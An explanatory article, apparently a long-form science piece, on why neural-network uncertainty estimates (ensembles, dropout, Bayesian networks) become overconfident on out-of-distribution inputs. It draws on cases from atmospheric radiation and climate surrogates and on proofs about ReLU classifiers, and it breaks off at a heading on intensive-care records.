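# Why machine-learning uncertainty estimates fail on out-of-sample data along with the models they describe

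## How a model estimates its own uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) estimates how wrong a prediction may be. In machine learning, the prediction comes from a base model, a function whose internal numbers, or weights, a computer has adjusted to fit training examples. If a base model predicts a temperature of 20 °C from satellite measurements, for example, the uncertainty estimate might be ±2 °C. Scientists use these estimates, or error bars, to decide when to rely on a fast learned model and when to use a slower calculation, a measurement or a human expert instead. This works only if the error bars grow as the predictions get worse, and they often do not for inputs unlike the training examples.

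Most of the models concerned are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple units, each using weights to combine the previous layer's outputs. Training changes these weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe most such networks as deterministic functions, which always give the same output for the same input. That output has no error bar, so an uncertainty quantification (UQ) method has to add one.

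### Two meanings of "out-of-sample"

Researchers often call data "out-of-sample" when they have merely held it back from training. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists. A physicist trains a classifier on simulated energy deposits to tell electrons from protons, then scores it on an independent test set. If the test set comes from the same simulator, a good score shows that the classifier works on new examples of the same kind. The score may not hold for real detector data, because no simulator is perfect. The chapter also gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using well-lit studio photographs and is then used on dim indoor pictures taken through a scratched lens. Its score on held-back studio photographs is poor evidence of how well it will classify those pictures.

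The second situation is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. From here on, "out-of-sample" means outside the distribution of the training data, and held-back data from the same distribution count as in-sample. In *Creating and Evaluating Uncertainty Estimates with Neural Networks for Environmental-Science Applications*, Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues (2023) distinguish shift in which inputs fall outside the training range from shift in which the relation between input and outcome changes. In the second case, even an input that resembles the training data can have an outcome the model hasn't learned to expect from it.

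### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and it remains even for someone who knows the true relation between input and outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that relation. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, explains that someone who knew the exact probability of every outcome for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty about that input, even if several outcomes were possible. For example, the toss of a coin known to be fair has only aleatoric uncertainty.

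Haynes and colleagues explain that mathematicians and machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty differently. In mathematics, aleatory uncertainty covers chance effects such as chaotic air flow, and everything else is epistemic. Machine-learning researchers usually take the dataset as given, so they count any uncertainty that originates in the data as aleatory, whether it comes from chance or ignorance. If some thermometers in a weather archive read one degree too high and nobody recorded which, a mathematician would call the resulting uncertainty epistemic because someone could check the thermometers, while a machine-learning researcher would call it aleatory because it originates in the data.

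The machine-learning version therefore depends on the dataset. Adding an informative input variable tends to lower the aleatory part, but it can also raise the epistemic part, because the network has a more complicated relation to learn from the same number of examples. For this reason, Haynes and colleagues object to the common habit of calling aleatory uncertainty "irreducible".

Calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible" is also misleading, and more seriously so for out-of-sample use, because more data does not always reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this by constructing a case in which the outcome depends, without any noise, on a hidden yes-or-no fact, and data from the setting where the model operates never bear on that fact. The uncertainty stays at log 2, that of a fair coin toss, however much of this data one collects. A single observation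 of a different kind removes it entirely, so whether more data will help depends on which data one can get.

### Where the error bar comes from

The most direct method gives a network two outputs instead of one: a mean m, which serves as the prediction, and a variance s², whose square root is the error bar. For a training example with true value y, the loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

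log(s²)/2 + (y − m)²/(2s²)

Up to a constant, this is minus the logarithm of the probability density that a bell curve with mean m and variance s² assigns to y. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained their regression networks with it. The first term rises with s² and the second falls. Suppose the prediction misses by 2. With s² = 1 the loss is 2.00, and with s² = 16 it is 1.51. The minimum, 1.19, lies at s² = 4, which is exactly the squared error. The general result follows from setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero:

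1/(2s²) = (y − m)²/(2s⁴), so s² = (y − m)²

Where many training examples have nearly the same input, the best s² is their average squared error.

No training example carries a label for the variance s². Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that only the loss shapes it, through the errors of m. The loss is a sum over training examples, so a region without examples adds nothing to it, and the value of s² there is a by-product of weights fitted elsewhere. If m is off by 15 units in such a region, nothing in training has pushed s² towards 225. Valdenegro-Toro therefore warns students not to expect this kind of learned uncertainty to generalise beyond the training set. A milder problem can arise in-sample, when a network overfits its training examples and s² shrinks to match its small errors on them.

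A single network can also produce an ensemble of several predictions for one input, and their standard deviation (the spread) serves as the error bar. Haynes and colleagues gave a network 60 outputs and trained it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble, this score is the members' average distance from the true value, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. If all members coincide, it equals the absolute error. Spreading the members out lowers the score only where the true values also scatter. Haynes and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which the same input could lead to either of two quite different outcomes. The CRPS network placed members near both outcomes and scored 37 (lower is better), while a network trained on absolute error predicted values between them and scored 547. Here too, the spread depends on the scatter in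 the training data.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, each of which outputs its own mean and variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend using five networks of the same design, all trained on the full dataset but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The hope is that the networks will give similar answers where training data are dense, and different answers elsewhere because of their random starts. A toy problem with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve provides some evidence for this: combining networks improved the results, especially away from the points. But the networks train independently, and no term in the loss makes them disagree where training data are sparse.

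Monte Carlo dropout produces an ensemble with less computation. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random subset of units at each step, so that no unit comes to depend too heavily on the others. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) kept switching units off at prediction time. Running one input through the network many times then gives many slightly different answers. Their average is the prediction, and their variance plus a constant for noise is the square of the error bar. Gal and Ghahramani tested this on carbon dioxide records from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, predicting values well past the end of the training data. The ordinary network returned a nonsensical value with high confidence. The dropout version was no more accurate, but it had a wide band around its prediction. The width depended on the network's design, however. For a network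 with a different type of unit, they drew the band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The designer chooses a prior distribution before seeing any data, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training examples to give a posterior. To make a prediction, one draws many sets of weights from the posterior, runs the input through each resulting network, and uses the spread of the outputs as the error bar. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for networks with millions of weights, so practitioners fit an approximation, commonly a bell curve for each weight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on that approximation and on the prior. They add that even exact Bayesian averaging does not guarantee reliable estimates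 under distribution shift.

Other families of methods include Gaussian processes, which put a probability distribution over functions, and conformal prediction, which sets the width of its prediction intervals from the model's errors on held-out examples.

The methods do not all estimate the same kind of uncertainty. Haynes and colleagues write that, under the machine-learning definitions, a single network with a variance output or a CRPS ensemble captures only aleatory uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian networks capture only epistemic uncertainty if their loss is plain squared error, but can capture both kinds if it is probabilistic. According to He and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty consists of uncertainty about the type of model, its fitted weights, and the mismatch between training data and the data in use. They argue that capturing the mismatch requires the network to learn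 an internal representation in which distance reflects how unlike two inputs are. None of the methods above builds in such a representation.

### Splitting an ensemble's variance

When each member of an ensemble outputs a mean and a variance, the law of total variance divides the overall uncertainty in two:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Suppose five networks predict 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 °C, each with a variance of 3.6. The ensemble predicts their mean, 20 °C. The five predictions have a variance of 0.4, so the total variance is 4.0 and the error bar, its square root, is 2 °C. Researchers usually treat the 3.6 as aleatoric uncertainty and the 0.4 as epistemic.

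For classifiers, the corresponding split uses entropy, which is zero when one class is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the members' averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty, the average of the members' entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) identifies these as the most widely used mathematical definitions in machine learning, but argues that the aleatoric-epistemic split behind them contains contradictions.

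Both parts are calculated from the networks' own outputs, and the "epistemic" part measures only how much the networks disagree. *Position* (2025), a critique of the traditional vocabulary, finds three conflicting definitions of epistemic uncertainty in the literature: disagreement between models, the number of models that could plausibly explain the data, and how well the training data support a prediction. The choice of definition may matter little near plentiful data, but it matters a great deal far from it, where five similar networks can agree closely on an answer that the training data do not support at all. Epistemic uncertainty is then almost zero if it is measured as disagreement, but large if it is measured as lack of support.

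### Testing an error bar

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues judge uncertainty estimates by their calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right, and by whether uncertainty rises on data from a different distribution. Most standard tests address calibration. All the tests below require true values for comparison, which researchers usually have for held-back in-sample data but often lack for other data.

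Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval. It should be about 95% for 95% intervals. Very wide intervals can easily reach that level, so their width must be measured too.

The ratio of spread to error is the average predicted standard deviation divided by the root-mean-square error of the predictions. The ideal is 1, and a lower value means the model is overconfident. Haynes and colleagues computed it for networks that estimate dewpoint, a measure of humidity, at 256 heights in the atmosphere, using weather-balloon readings as the truth. On in-sample data, their four UQ methods made almost equally good predictions, with errors of about 5 °C, but their uncertainty estimates were not equally good. The ratio was 0.91 for a network with a mean and variance output, 0.88 for the CRPS ensemble and only 0.17 for Monte Carlo dropout, which they had trained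 on squared error.

The usual measure for classifiers is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier labels 60 images at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, then labels 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The first group has a gap of 10 percentage points and the second has none, so the expected calibration error is 6 points.

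The discard test instead checks whether a model's uncertainty estimates are higher for cases with larger errors. It removes the most uncertain cases in stages and measures whether the error on the rest falls. A model can pass with error bars that are far too narrow, as long as they are widest where its errors are largest. When Haynes and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to predict thunderstorms around Taiwan, their model was overconfident at every level of spread, but its error fell in 18 of 19 discard steps.

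The five networks' prediction of 20 ± 2 °C can illustrate the kind of failure that these tests may miss. Suppose the input is in-sample and the true temperature is 23 °C. The error is 1.5 standard deviations, and the 95% interval, roughly 16 to 24 °C, contains the truth. This is an ordinary error, since a well-calibrated model with bell-curve errors would miss by at least that much about 13% of the time. Now suppose an out-of-sample input produces the same five means and variances, but the true temperature is 35 °C. The error is 7.5 standard deviations, and under the bell curve a miss at least that large has a chance of less than one in a trillion. This is a catastrophic error, meaning that the truth lies far from both the prediction and its interval. It is catastrophic because the miss is so large relative to the error bar. If the error bar had been 10 °C, the same 15-degree miss would have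 been 1.5 standard deviations, and the error bar would have warned the user that a miss of that size was plausible.

Averages hide errors far larger than the error bar when they are rare. Suppose 1,000 predictions each have an error bar of 2 °C, and 999 of them have a root-mean-square error of 2 °C while one misses by 15 °C. The ratio of spread to error is still 0.97, and the one large miss lowers coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points.

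## Atmospheric radiation: five uncertainty methods that failed together

Lagerquist, Ebert-Uphoff and two colleagues at Colorado State University and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) designed an experiment to look directly for catastrophic errors. In *Machine-learned uncertainty quantification is not magic* (2023), they trained neural networks with five uncertainty quantification methods on realistic atmospheres, then ran them on invented ones. A physical model supplied the true answers for both.

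### The radiation calculation and its surrogate

Radiative transfer is the passage of radiation through the atmosphere. Gases and clouds absorb and scatter some of the incoming sunlight, while the ground and the air give off infrared radiation. This exchange warms some layers of air and cools others, so a weather model has to recalculate it throughout a forecast for every column of air on its grid.

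The most accurate radiation models treat the spectrum line by line and are far too slow for forecasting. *Estimating Full Longwave and Shortwave Radiative Transfer with Neural Networks* (Lagerquist, Turner and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular compromise, the Rapid Radiative Transfer Model (RRTM), which is nearly as accurate and millions of times faster. The RRTM and its variants still use 20–50% of a weather model's total computing. Weather models therefore run the RRTM only at intervals, such as every 20th time step, and hold its results constant in between, according to the *ML4RT* project page of CIRA, the Colorado institute where Lagerquist works. This can make forecasts less accurate.

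A surrogate avoids the compromise if it is fast enough to run at every step. Lagerquist and colleagues trained one network for sunlight that ran 7,510 times faster than the RRTM, and another for infrared that ran 90 times faster. On in-sample data, the sunlight network's heating rates had a root-mean-square error of 0.14 K per day. But Hafner, Shamekh and colleagues (2025), in *Representing Subgrid-Scale Cloud Effects in a Radiation Parameterization using Machine Learning*, write that the speed-up from radiation surrogates has proved limited in practice, and that programmers can also make the physical code faster.

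A larger worry is that a purely statistical surrogate may not work outside the range of its training data, for example in a future climate. The weather model could switch back to the RRTM in such cases, but only if wide error bars identified them.

### Real atmospheres in training, invented ones in testing

The uncertainty experiment covered only shortwave (solar) radiation. Lagerquist, Turner and colleagues (2024) described the design in a conference abstract with the same title as the preprint. The network takes a profile of one air column, including temperature, humidity, liquid cloud water, cloud ice and ozone. It predicts the heating rate at every height and two boundary fluxes, the sunlight leaving the top of the atmosphere and the sunlight reaching the ground. The network is a U-net++, a design for images that can also treat a column as a one-dimensional image and detect patterns across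 neighbouring heights.

The training profiles came from the Global Forecast System, NOAA's global weather model. For the validation and test data, the researchers altered the profiles, for instance by adding fictitious layers of cloud and ozone. Cloud water in the training profiles peaked at 1.3 g per cubic metre. The fictitious clouds reached 2.5 g in the validation data and 5 g in the test data, nearly four times the training maximum.

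Unlike most out-of-sample tests, this design gave the researchers true values everywhere, because the RRTM can calculate the answer for any profile. The same RRTM produced every answer, so the relation between input and outcome stayed the same and only the inputs moved out of range.

They tried five UQ methods, so that the result would not hinge on one:

- a multi-model ensemble of networks with different random starts
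- a single network that outputs an ensemble and learns from the CRPS loss
- a Bayesian neural network
- a multi-model ensemble of CRPS networks
- a Bayesian network with the CRPS loss

All five methods were extremely overconfident on both the validation and the test data, and all five often made catastrophic errors. The validation result is particularly bad because the researchers used those moderately perturbed profiles to choose between versions of their models. This should have favoured versions that coped with strange profiles, but the selected versions still failed on them. CIRA describes this as a model that "silently fails". The two abstracts report no scores, so they don't show how frequent the catastrophic errors were or whether one method did less badly than the rest.

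The shared failure is less surprising given how the methods learn. A good surrogate matches the RRTM closely on ordinary profiles, so the CRPS loss keeps its predicted spread narrow there, and nothing in training widens the spread for a cloud far denser than any in the data. The networks in the multi-model ensemble start from different weights but fit the same profiles. The Bayesian network's weight distributions also come from those profiles, along with a prior that wasn't designed for fictitious clouds.

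The two hybrids each combine an aleatory estimate with an epistemic one. *Uncertainty quantification for deep learning* (van Leeuwen, Chiu and Yang, 2025) surveyed UQ methods and found that they cover uncertainty only partially, which is a reason to combine them, but combining two estimates doesn't help much when both are too small for the same reason.

In a made-up example, five networks have learned that heating inside a cloud rises by 1.95, 1.98, 2.00, 2.02 and 2.05 K per day for each gram of water per cubic metre. These slopes fit the training data up to 1.3 g. At 5 g, the networks predict 10 K per day on average, with a spread of 0.17. If the true heating levels off at 5 K per day, the error is about 29 times the spread. The spread grew to nearly four times its value at 1.3 g, but it reflects only the differences between the five slopes. It doesn't include the error from extending a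 straight line beyond the point where heating levels off, which is common to all five networks.

### Lightly perturbed training data

The researchers then repeated the experiment, changing only the training profiles, which they lightly perturbed. The new models did much better on the heavily perturbed test data, which Lagerquist and colleagues still describe as far out-of-sample for both sets of models.

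Lagerquist and colleagues explain the improvement in terms of directions of change, which might be more water in a cloud or extra ozone at some height. In the preprint, they call these directions basis vectors and report that once the training data included a little variation along each one, the UQ methods could extrapolate along them "with some success". They compare this to Ebert-Uphoff and Deng's earlier finding, from work on causal discovery in environmental data, that a model can't learn a causal mechanism that is never active in the training data.

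On this account, whether the training data varied at all in a given direction matters a great deal, perhaps more than how far they varied. If the data never include an ozone layer at an unusual height, nothing in training teaches the network its effect. A few examples of small shifts in height allow training to correct both the prediction and the spread.

But light perturbations also bring the training data closer to the test data, which may explain part of the gain. In the made-up case above, cloud water already varied in training, and a few clouds at 3 g would have helped simply by revealing the bend. Comparing the two training sets doesn't separate the two effects. One way to separate them would be to use a training set that reached further in some directions and left others unchanged.

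Either way, the result qualifies the researchers' statement that uncertainty from out-of-sample data is "fundamentally unresolvable". It may be unresolvable from the clean profiles, but training on a different kind of data resolved some of it. These data were also easy to produce, since the RRTM can label any number of invented profiles. For their earlier surrogate, Lagerquist and colleagues had similarly multiplied old standard profiles of carbon dioxide and other trace gases by random noise, so that the training data included many concentrations well above today's.

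Someone has to know which directions to perturb, however, and here the same people designed both the training and the test perturbations. A user who expects thicker clouds can add them to the training data, but this offers no obvious protection against a change that nobody thought of. Even with the right directions, the new models did not generalise fully to the heavily perturbed profiles. The researchers call the remaining performance "somewhat concerning" and discourage overreliance on machine-learned UQ, especially in operational forecasting.

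### From the present climate to a warmer one

A surrogate trained on the present climate and then run inside a climate projection will face a shift in its inputs, because the projection is meant to simulate a warmer climate. That shift is harder to dismiss as an artificial stress test than the clouds in the test data, which a forecaster may never encounter.

Bhouri, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-fidelity climate model parameterization for better generalization and extrapolation*, studied convection, the rising of warm, moist air that builds thunderstorms. Convection happens on scales smaller than a climate model's grid boxes, so the model has to approximate its effect on temperature and humidity. The team used a detailed model that simulates storms almost explicitly and a simpler model that uses approximate formulas and takes less computation. They trained on three months of the present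 climate from the detailed model and a full year from the simpler model with the sea surface 8 K warmer. They tested on a year from the detailed model with the sea surface 4 K warmer.

Their UQ method was an ensemble of 128 networks, modified in a way meant to keep the members' predictions from being too similar. Each member adds the output of a trainable network to that of a network with fixed random weights. Training can cancel out the random network's contribution where there are data, but elsewhere it remains and differs between members.

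The combined model first predicts the lower-compute model's output and then converts it into the higher-compute model's. For heating, it was the only model tested that had a positive R² at every height (an R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average). Its mean R² was 0.62. An ensemble of the same size trained only on the present climate had a negative R² at some heights. Bhouri and colleagues also found that the combined model's uncertainty rose with its error, and that both were largest in the tropics.

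The error bars behaved sensibly here, but the test was less out-of-sample than it looks, because the low-compute model had already covered this climate. Humidity in the test was on average 1.96 standard deviations above the mean of the present-climate training data, but only 0.33 below the mean of the low-compute 8 K data, well inside that data's range. Uncertainty that rises with error can also still be much too small, as the discard test in the previous section showed.

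In *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations*, Sun, Pahlavan and colleagues (2023) built surrogate models to predict the drag that gravity waves exert on high-altitude winds. Gravity waves are ripples in the air set off by storms, weather fronts and mountains. The researchers trained the models on a pre-industrial climate and tested them on one with four times the carbon dioxide and a sea surface 4 K warmer. For both storm waves and frontal waves, they compared a Bayesian neural network, Monte Carlo dropout and a variational autoencoder. The variational autoencoder compresses each input into a probability distribution over a few numbers, draws samples from it, and makes a prediction from each sample.

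In the original climate, all three gave useful but slightly narrow error bars, with a ratio of spread to error between 0.72 and 0.82 for storm waves. In the warmer climate, the relation between uncertainty and error stayed much the same for the frontal-wave surrogates. For storm waves, the Bayesian and dropout networks made considerably larger errors at the same stated uncertainty, and Sun and colleagues call them "confidently wrong". The autoencoder did better, because its uncertainty rose noticeably and its errors grew less at a given level of uncertainty. The researchers caution that this is one test case and that tuning might narrow the differences.

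The methods and the warming were the same for both kinds of wave, so the difference probably lies in the inputs. Sun and colleagues measured how far outlying inputs lay from the centre of the training data, and divided the distance in the warmer climate by that in the original one. A ratio of 1 means no change.

| | Storm waves | Frontal waves |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for the input that drives the waves | 3.62 | 1.10 |
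| Ratio for temperature | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| R² of an ordinary network, original climate | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| R² of an ordinary network, warmer climate | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The input that drives storm waves is the heat released by convection, and it moved far outside its old range. Temperature shifted more for the frontal waves but did little harm. The overall shift in the inputs may therefore be a poor guide to whether an error bar will stay reliable, and the inputs that most affect the outcome need separate attention.

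Retraining on a little data from the new climate restored much of the lost accuracy. Sun and colleagues retrained one layer of the ordinary storm-wave network on a single month from the warmer simulation, about 1% of the original amount of data, and R² rose from 0.79 to 0.91. For the strongest waves it rose only from 0.36 to 0.51, since one month contains few of them. It reached 0.68 when the loss gave strong waves more weight. Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Emulating Ocean Climate Variability across CO2 forcing*, found a similar improvement for an ocean surrogate without UQ. The surrogate's predictions were too cold everywhere in a warmer climate. Retraining on 40 daily samples from a warming simulation removed that uniform bias, although some regions then became too warm. Both results fit the light-perturbation experiment, but they concern the accuracy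 of predictions, which can improve without the error bars improving.

### Surrogates since 2025

In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) built a neural-network surrogate for convection and used a conventional scheme in its place when the network's predicted error was high. The network has a second set of outputs that predict its error, and the researchers rank each predicted error against those on the validation data. With thresholds at the 20th and 60th percentiles, for example, the climate model uses only the network below the 20th percentile, only the conventional scheme above the 60th, and an equal mix of the two halfway between.

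The network learned from one climate model's data and then ran inside another model, which is itself a distribution shift, and versions trained with added noise stayed stable for at least 20 simulated years. Heuer and colleagues argue that in a changed climate the network would become less confident and the conventional scheme would take over, but the 20-year runs used historical conditions and so don't test this. The error outputs also learned from the network's errors on training examples, much like the variance output of an ordinary probabilistic network. If they stay low on an unfamiliar input, a wrong prediction gets full weight. Heuer and colleagues accept that a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs might be more reliable out-of-sample, and chose their method partly because it is easier to use.

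In *Probabilistic Emulation of the Community Radiative Transfer Model Using Machine Learning*, Howard, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict what a weather satellite should measure, with an error bar for each infrared channel. They propose using the network only where its predicted error is low. On test data, its errors were about 20% larger overall than predicted, and it systematically underestimated the largest ones.

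That test was in-sample. The data were 151 simulated satellite scans from a single month, taken at six-hour intervals, and Howard and colleagues split them at random, so a test scan could easily have a training scan from six hours earlier. They conclude that the network should give physically reasonable predictions on out-of-sample data, because an analysis of which inputs drive its outputs matched the known physics. That match is some evidence about the predictions but much weaker evidence about the error bars, and the analysis used scenes from the same month. One of their own checks is evidence against this conclusion. High in the atmosphere, where water vapour barely varied in training, the network's sensitivity to water vapour departed sharply from the physical model's. They consider this harmless because water vapour at that height has almost no effect on what the satellite measures.

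Other researchers have tried to reduce how much the surrogate must extrapolate. Hafner and colleagues train a network on only the effect of clouds on heating rates and keep the physical calculation for clear sky, which responds correctly to more greenhouse gas. *A Deep-Learning Framework for the Generalized Emulation of Atmospheric Radiative Transfer* (2026) describes a microwave surrogate trained on nearly 100 million profiles to cover a wide variety of conditions. Those profiles come from a reconstruction of past weather, so their coverage is limited for a climate warmer than the record.

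Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *No Epoch Like the Present* that a large share of studies on climate surrogates omit out-of-sample tests, and that many of the rest rely on unrealistic changes such as uniform warming of the sea surface. They propose training on the cooler season and testing on the warmer one, which requires no new simulations. In three of four regions, across up to 200 small networks, those with lower errors on this test also tended to have lower errors when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. The test measures accuracy, but researchers could also use the same split to check coverage or the ratio of spread to error.

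Even when researchers test a surrogate on a warmer climate, the uncertainty ranges they report may measure something other than the surrogate's error. *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026) uses a test climate more than 4 °C above pre-industrial levels, well beyond its fine-tuning data. Its uncertainty ranges come from resampling the ten members of an ensemble, so they measure how much the results depend on which simulated weather happened to occur. A bias common to all ten members would not widen them.

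*GCMagicc v1* (2026) bases its error bars on the surrogate's errors when tested on climate models it had never seen. Its developers leave out one family of related climate models at a time, train on the others, and record how far the surrogate's warming estimates are off for the missing family. They then add errors drawn from this record to the surrogate's estimates of real-world warming. None of the five methods in the radiation experiment could offer error bars based on such tests. The width will be about right if the real climate differs from the models roughly as much as the model families differ from one another, and too narrow if all the families share the same mistake.

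## Classifiers far from their training data: why confidence rises

In the made-up cloud example, five networks extended straight lines past the point where the true relation bent, and their spread grew far too little. A classifier that extends straight lines can do worse, because its stated uncertainty can shrink as the input moves away from the training data. A proof shows that this happens for one very common kind of network under fairly weak conditions.

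### A patchwork of linear pieces

The proof concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on, passing a linear function of its inputs to the next layer, or off, contributing nothing.

A network with one input x and output 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1) has two hidden units, which switch on at x = 0 and x = 1. Below 0 both units are off and the slope is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first is on and the slope is 2. Above 1 both are on, and the slope stays at −1 however large x becomes because neither unit switches again.

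Larger networks work the same way. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) write the class scores as f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a depend only on which units are on. The points where a unit switches on or off divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a. The description also fits networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling, so it covers many image classifiers.

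Each region is convex, meaning that a straight segment between two of its points never leaves it. A straight line outwards from the origin therefore can't leave a region and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, the line crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region forever. The training examples affect V and a in that region only through weights that the network also uses elsewhere.

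### From a growing gap to near-certainty

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two classes, the probability of the leading class depends only on the gap g between the scores:

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

Hein and colleagues' theorem follows from applying softmax to the outermost region. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α. Once αx has entered its final region, the gap between classes k and l is

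α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

where v_k is the row of V that belongs to class k. The second part is constant and the first grows in proportion to α. Along almost any direction one class has the steepest score, so its lead over every other class grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly for the steepest score, and a randomly chosen direction has no chance of being one of them. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have identical rows in V. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition, unless its output was constant anyway.

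Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5r at distance r from the origin. The confidence is about 0.73 at r = 2, 0.993 at r = 10 and 0.99995 at r = 20. If the training data all lie within r = 2, confidence is highest where there are no examples. At r = 20 the implied chance of error is about 1 in 22,000, and it would be the same even if the two classes were equally likely there.

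Rescaling the scores doesn't help. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for in-sample overconfidence, divides every score by a constant. In this example, dividing by 2 only doubles the distance at which the classifier reaches a given confidence.

The result covers ReLU networks and others made of linear pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) stresses this limit because people often overstate the result. Hein and colleagues also prove the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps shrink towards zero, so the scores become equal and every class gets about the same probability.

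The theorem also doesn't specify the distance at which confidence becomes excessive. To measure this distance, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN). Most of these inputs are no longer valid images, because their pixel values exceed the permitted maximum. This limit also means that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. The digit network's average confidence was 46% on noise within the permitted range, compared with 99% on digits. But when the researchers forced the multiplied pixel values back into that range, nearly all of the noise images still received more than 95% confidence.

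Other inputs, such as time, have no upper bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to classifiers that take a brain scan and a future time and predict the state of the disease. The theorem describes what happens as that time goes to infinity, but the paper reports that the limiting behaviour sets in at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the observed time points.

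Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce this overconfidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confidence on them and on the nearby inputs where confidence was highest. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the ideal for ten classes, with no loss of accuracy. On photographs from a related dataset, CIFAR-100, its confidence stayed at 76%. As with the lightly perturbed atmospheres, the remedy worked for the kind of input that the researchers had thought to include. It also didn't remove the outermost regions, and multiplying an input by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence.

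### Uncertainty scores from ensembles and dropout

One might hope that several networks would disagree far from the data even if each of them is certain. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this by scaling a single feature and leaving the others alone, as if one measurement in a patient's record had gone wrong. They proved that four common uncertainty scores then converge to fixed values:

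- the highest class probability
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks
- the entropy of the averaged probabilities
- the mutual information, which is the epistemic part of the entropy split described earlier

The proof covers both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, because each dropout pass is a ReLU network. It assumes that, for every network in the ensemble, V has no zero entries in the final region, so that every class score keeps changing as the feature grows. A decision boundary parallel to the scaled feature would break this assumption. In one of the paper's toy problems, about 6% of the plotted points had a zero entry. The proof doesn't cover features that take only a few discrete values.

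An uncertainty score that stops changing far from the training data can settle at a high or a low value. For a single network, Ulmer and Cinà show that the prediction approaches certainty in one class as a feature is scaled up, provided that the feature affects no two class scores equally. For an ensemble, the limit depends on how far the members agree. If three of five networks become certain of class A and two of class B, the averaged probabilities settle at 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy settles at 97% of its maximum, which is a clear warning. If all five become certain of class A, the entropy settles at zero. The theorem shows that the score stops responding to distance, but the conclusion that it stops at a low value also depends on the fact that members often share their errors.

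Agreement was the usual outcome in a test on synthetic data. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) asked what natural scientists can expect when they sort measurements into two classes, such as two types of particle collision. They generated points with two features and known class probabilities, and trained six methods on up to 10,000 of them. Most of the data lay within a radius of 20 or 30, depending on the dataset. They then queried the models at radii of 80–120 and 700–1,000.

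All six methods were reasonably well calibrated in-sample. Far from the training data, an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a loss meant to encourage disagreement, and Monte Carlo dropout all gave probabilities of about 1 with uncertainties of about 0, and more training data didn't change this. In one run, the ordinary ensemble's members diverged, which Grefsrud and colleagues regard as unusual. A fourth neural method, evidential deep learning, gave noisier but still mostly extreme probabilities. A Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 with high uncertainty.

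Grefsrud and colleagues also varied the size of the networks and the training settings. Some settings led to moderate probabilities far from the data, but only in networks that had learned the in-sample task badly. Replacing ReLU with tanh, which levels off, sometimes raised the uncertainty. The Gaussian process failed in a different way when the two classes were statistically identical. Its fitted variance shrank towards zero as data accumulated, and so did its uncertainty everywhere.

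### Tests on intensive-care records

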